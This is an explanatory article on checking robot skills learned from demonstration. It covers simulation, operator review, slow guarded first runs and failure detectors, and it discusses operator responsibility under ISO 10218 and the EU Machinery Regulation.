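| Simulation over many variations | Coverage errors | Every change to the skill or its working conditions |
| Operator inspection in place | Intent errors, and obstacles missing from the model | Before the first run, and whenever something has moved |
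| Slow, guarded first run | Contact errors, and harm from anything missed so far | Every new skill, object or gripper |
| Monitoring during execution | Occasional failures, and failures after conditions change | Every run |

This order suits keyframe skills and trajectory models. With a neural policy, software has to test each action chunk just before the arm executes it, and more depends on simulation and the guarded run. The example here is the simpler case of a keyframe skill, learned from eight kinesthetic demonstrations, that carries a full cup across a table and pours it into a bowl.

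### Feedback during teaching

A teacher who is watching the cup while guiding the arm towards the bowl can easily bend a joint almost to its limit. In *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) describe a headset overlay they built to warn the teacher as this happens. An arc appears around any joint within 30 degrees of its limit and turns red over the last 10. The two parts of the arm closest to each other light up as the gap between them shrinks. A coloured ellipsoid appears at the gripper when the arm nears a singularity.

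Thirty-six novices took part in the test of the overlay, in three groups of 12. They first taught a seven-jointed arm to put a block partway into a hole. One group used the overlay. Another had no overlay and watched the robot reproduce the task after three demonstrations, then gave three more. The third had both kinds of help. Everyone then taught the robot a second task, pouring from a bottle, without either kind of help, so this task measured what people had learned from the first.

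| | Replay only | Overlay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: demonstrations that succeeded | 78% | 86% | 94% |
| Insertion: active time per demonstration | 16.7 s | 17.5 s | 15.8 s |
| Insertion: skills the robot ran successfully | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Pouring: demonstrations that succeeded | 49% | 83% | 82% |
| Pouring: active time per demonstration | 20.2 s | 11.8 s | 11.5 s |
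| Pouring: skills the robot ran successfully | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The overlay clearly helped people demonstrate pouring, even after they took the headset off. The evidence that it produced better skills is much weaker. The robot poured successfully with 21 of the 24 skills taught by people who had used the overlay and 8 of the 12 taught by people who had not. Chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly one time in five. For insertion, the overlay made no visible difference to the robot's success.

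The overlay-only group did worse than the replay-only group on one safety measure. While demonstrating the pour, the overlay-only group kept the closest parts of the arm 10.7 cm apart on average, compared with 12.4 cm for the replay-only group. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the overlay improved people's respect for the arm's limits, but that holds mainly for the insertion task, where the overlay was on.

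The robot learned only from successful demonstrations, yet it failed to insert the block with 10 of the 36 skills, so good demonstrations don't remove the need for later checks. The overlay shows only the limits of the robot's own body. In the cup example, it keeps the teacher from recording eight demonstrations with the elbow bent to its limit, but it doesn't show that the robot hasn't learned that the cup must stay upright. The pouring test would not have exposed a spill either, because the bottle contained no liquid.

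### Automatic tests, then simulation

Next, the teacher has to write down the conditions that must hold during the task. For example, the cup might have to stay within 10 degrees of upright until it is over the bowl, and the arm and cup might have to stay at least 5 cm from everything else on the way. Software can test only the conditions the teacher writes down, so it is worth asking the teacher directly what must never happen to the object.

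A program can then sample 300 motions from the keyframes, have the planner fill in the paths, and test every point on each path. Suppose 40 of the motions tip the cup, all between two upright waypoints. The planner must also apply the constraint along the path, since tightening it at the waypoints would not fix this. After that change, all 300 motions pass. The tests use only computer time, so the program can repeat them after every edit.

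The engineer then simulates the skill with the bowl in several hundred positions, adding the measured errors in the positions of the robot, bowl and cup. The most useful result is a map of where the skill works. If the robot pours accurately when the bowl is in the front two-thirds of the table but misses when it is further back, the teacher can record more demonstrations or accept the limit. Tape could mark the permitted area, but people can ignore it, so a camera system that blocks the run when the bowl is outside the area is a stronger safeguard.

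### What the operator adds

By the time the operator puts on a headset, the skill keeps the cup upright and the software has a record of where the bowl may stand. The operator notices two things that no program was testing for: a toolbox left in the arm's path since the last scan, and screws filling the bowl on the table.

Running the automatic checks first removes many of the faulty skills before the operator sees them, which adds to the risk that the operator will trust the remaining ones too much. Specific questions may help more than a single approval button, because an operator who has to say where the elbow passes and what is in the bowl must at least look at both.

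A series of checks can also let through more faults than their individual catch rates suggest. Suppose 50 skills in 1,000 are faulty, and the automatic tests and the operator each catch 80% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 2 faulty skills get past both. But if 10 of the 50 faults are slipping grips that neither check can reveal, all 10 get through, along with one or two of the other 40, so about 12 faulty skills reach the real robot. A third check that also shows only the path would miss the same 10.

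The checks miss three faults in the cup skill for the same reason. The cup is wet today, it is fuller than it was in the demonstrations, and the overlay may show the gap at the shelf as a centimetre or two wider than it is.

### A slow and guarded first run

The first run should be safe even if every earlier check was wrong. People stay outside the arm's reach or behind a fence, and the arm moves only while the operator holds down an enabling switch. The robot's safety controller limits speed and force independently of the skill, so a fault in the skill cannot raise the limits. The cup holds cold water, and a tray catches what spills.

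Running the robot slowly gives the operator more time to react. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has long limited manual operation at reduced speed to 250 mm per second. If the operator takes 0.7 seconds to release the switch, the gripper travels about 18 cm at that speed, compared with 70 cm at 1 metre per second. The moving arm also has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

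The first run uses an empty cup and shows the real distance to the shelf. The second uses a full, wet cup, which slides in the gripper, so the operator fits rubber pads to the fingers.

However, slow runs hide faults that depend on speed. Running the same path at a fraction k of full speed multiplies every acceleration by k². The cup from the earlier example is 8 cm wide, is full to 5 mm below the rim, and has a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² at full speed.

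| Speed | Sideways acceleration | Rise of the water at one side |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.125 m/s² | 0.5 mm |
| 50% | 0.5 m/s² | 2.0 mm |
| 75% | 1.125 m/s² | 4.6 mm |
| 100% | 2 m/s² | 8.2 mm |

The cup passes the test at three-quarters of full speed but spills at full speed. The operator therefore has to either raise the speed in stages and test again at each stage, or permanently limit the speed to the highest that has passed.

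Slowing a neural policy can change its actions as well as their speed. A rolling ball or a falling towel doesn't slow down with the arm, so the camera records a different sequence of images and the policy may choose different actions. A successful slow run is then weaker evidence of how the policy will behave at full speed, and limits on force and on the space the arm may enter are more useful.

### Monitoring later runs

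A skill that runs well once can still fail occasionally, so later runs need monitoring. Simple measurements can do much of this for the cup skill. Software can stop the arm if it strays from the approved path or a joint meets unexpected resistance, and a sensor in the gripper can detect when the cup is no longer there.

A neural policy has no approved path to compare with. Its monitor has to judge from the camera images, or from the policy's internal response to them, whether the run is going wrong. One such failure detector is FLOAT, from *ARMADA*, a 2026 system in which people supervise several robots at once (not the earlier headset system of the same name). FLOAT compares the run so far with every demonstration in the training data. The policy's image encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers. Let c(eᵢ, rⱼ) measure the difference between image i of a demonstration and image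 j of the run. The cost of matching the two is

W = min Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ c(eᵢ, rⱼ),

where the weight μᵢⱼ is the extent to which image j is matched with image i. The minimum is over all choices of weights that use every image in the demonstration equally and every image in the run equally. FLOAT takes the lowest cost over all the demonstrations and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold based on earlier successful runs. If the robot knocks over a cup of marbles, the images that follow resemble no demonstration and the cost climbs.

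*ARMADA* reports results for two tasks in detail, pouring marbles into a bowl and hanging a mug on a holder. The comparison includes two detectors that evaluate each moment separately. One measures the distance to the most similar images in the demonstrations, and the other, VIB-ILCtrl, estimates the policy's uncertainty.

| Detector | Marbles: failures caught | Marbles: false alarms | Mug: failures caught | Mug: false alarms |
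|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOAT | 98% | 9% | 78% | 18% |
| Nearest images | 87% | 57% | 71% | 68% |
| VIB-ILCtrl | 43% | 4% | 36% | 8% |

The false-alarm figures are the share of successful runs that set off an alarm. FLOAT is clearly the best of the three. Its accuracy averages nearly 95% over four tasks but varies widely between them. For the mug, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs is only 80%.

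As with human reviewers, false alarms can outnumber real ones when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, a detector with FLOAT's marble results would catch 49 of the failures and raise 83 false alarms. With the mug results, it would catch 39 failures and raise 167 false alarms, so about four alarms in five would be false. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the alarms.

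A failure counts as caught if the alarm comes at any time during the failed run, even when the marbles are already on the table, so a caught failure has not necessarily been prevented. *ARMADA* describes FLOAT as reacting only once a run has departed from the demonstrations, and sometimes noticeably late. FLOAT can also raise a false alarm when the robot takes unusually long over a grasp. It cannot guard the first run, because each test began with 30 real runs to set the alarm threshold.

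Another family of detectors, called SAFE, reads the policy's internal state. A small neural network trained on successful and failed runs turns that state into a risk score at each moment. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the alarm threshold from the scores of past successful runs. The user chooses a false-alarm rate α, and the actual rate should stay at about α or below if future runs resemble the past ones. A new object or different lighting can break that condition.

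In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under such changes and tried to improve it by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They report F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged over nine values of α. With the policy π0 on a real robot, SAFE scored 0.41 and the best improved version scored 0.58, both below the 0.73 that calling every run a failure would have scored.

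That comparison is a little unfair to the detectors. About 58% of the test runs failed, which raises the score of a rule that always predicts failure, and a well-chosen threshold could beat the average over nine thresholds. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the best detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure. All these real-robot scores come from changed conditions, such as new objects, clutter and different lighting, so they do not show how well the detectors work in familiar conditions. For π0, SAFE used 86 labelled real runs, 55 of them failures. The method of Rajaprakash and colleagues could reduce the need for such runs by training the detector in simulation and using real runs only to set the threshold.

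A failure detector is therefore a reasonable way to call for help and save a batch of work, but this evidence does not justify relying on one to keep the arm away from a person.

### Who answers for a wrong approval?

The operator should be involved in the check because an engineer working from a model may not know that the cup is full, that the bowl is the wrong one or that a colleague usually reaches across the table at ten o'clock. But when the operator's approval is the last step before the robot runs, people may be too quick to hold the operator responsible for whatever follows.

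But the operator may not understand what they are approving. Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*, argue that non-expert teachers struggle to tell what a robot has learned, and that being responsible for its performance adds to their burden. Their paper proposes an experiment and has no results, but the interviews by Bilal and colleagues fit the argument. One participant said of the robot, "I'm not sure if it's learning from me", and thought it might only be recording. Others did not know how much weight the robot gave to early demonstrations compared with late ones.

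Operators need time to check a skill and the freedom to reject it, as well as the knowledge to judge it. In the collision experiment, people took about 12 seconds to judge a motion in a headset, and walking around the table to look behind things takes longer. An operator with 40 skills to approve before a shift starts may not have that time. An agency worker may also feel unable to stop a line that a supervisor wants running. An approval logged under either pressure is poor evidence that anybody judged the skill to be safe.

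Safety engineers have long preferred protection that doesn't depend on attention, such as a fence. They first try to remove a hazard through design, then use guards and automatic limits, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. A preview belongs near the bottom of that list because it protects people only if somebody notices the danger and acts on it.

A fence cannot stop the robot from pouring into the wrong bowl. It makes sense for operators to judge whether a skill does what was intended, and for the people who design and run the cell to make sure that a wrong judgement cannot injure anyone. A useful test is to imagine an operator who approves every skill without looking. If that could seriously injure someone, the cell needs better protection, and blaming the operator would miss the cause. If the worst result is a broken cup, it is fair to hold the operator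 responsible, provided they had time to check and the right to refuse.

The main objection is that many firms buy lightweight robots so that people can work beside them without fences. Limits on speed and force can replace the fence, but only for some objects. A force limit that makes a light bump harmless won't prevent a burn from hot tea or a cut from a knife. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which objects users may teach the robot to carry without a fence, and should not leave that decision to whoever is wearing the headset.

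### What standards and European law cover

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part on the robot itself and another on robot applications and cells. This division suggests that a skill taught on site belongs to the application, so whoever is responsible for the cell would need to reassess the risk when a skill introduces a new tool, object or range of movement.

The main law in the European Union will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, as a Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. It sets health and safety requirements that machinery must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service, and requires an assessment to show that the machinery meets them.

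A skill taught on site usually comes after that assessment. The regulation defines a later change, including a digital one, as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

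Teaching the cup skill to a robot sold for teaching would probably not qualify, because the manufacturer foresaw that users would teach it. Teaching the same robot to carry knives past a walkway might qualify, if the manufacturer had not planned for such use and the cell now needs a light curtain wired into its safety controls. Under the regulation, a firm that builds machinery for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a workshop that assembles its own robot cell cannot leave all the responsibility with the company that made the arm.

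The rules on machine learning focus on safety functions. According to a summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as well as machinery with such systems built in. A learned system that stops the arm when it detects a hand would fall under this rule, but a neural policy that only pours water probably would not.

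It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stopped learning before the robot went into use, as most taught skills do. Intertek (2025) argues that it can, because the complex behaviour that concerns regulators comes from training, whether or not the training continues. This is the interpretation of one company, which sells certification.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must now add health and safety requirements for such systems. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements, which include human oversight.

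Under the amending law, an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or convenience do not count. A failure detector's classification could therefore depend on how its maker presents it. It may escape the stricter rules if sold as a way to prevent marble spills, but not if sold as protection for people nearby.

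Neither the regulation's definitions nor these amendments create a separate category for skills that users teach on site. Under both, much depends on whether the manufacturer foresaw the teaching and whether the learned part has a safety function. If the manufacturer foresaw it and the learned part has no safety function, a workshop could teach its robot a new skill every week without an outside body examining any of them.
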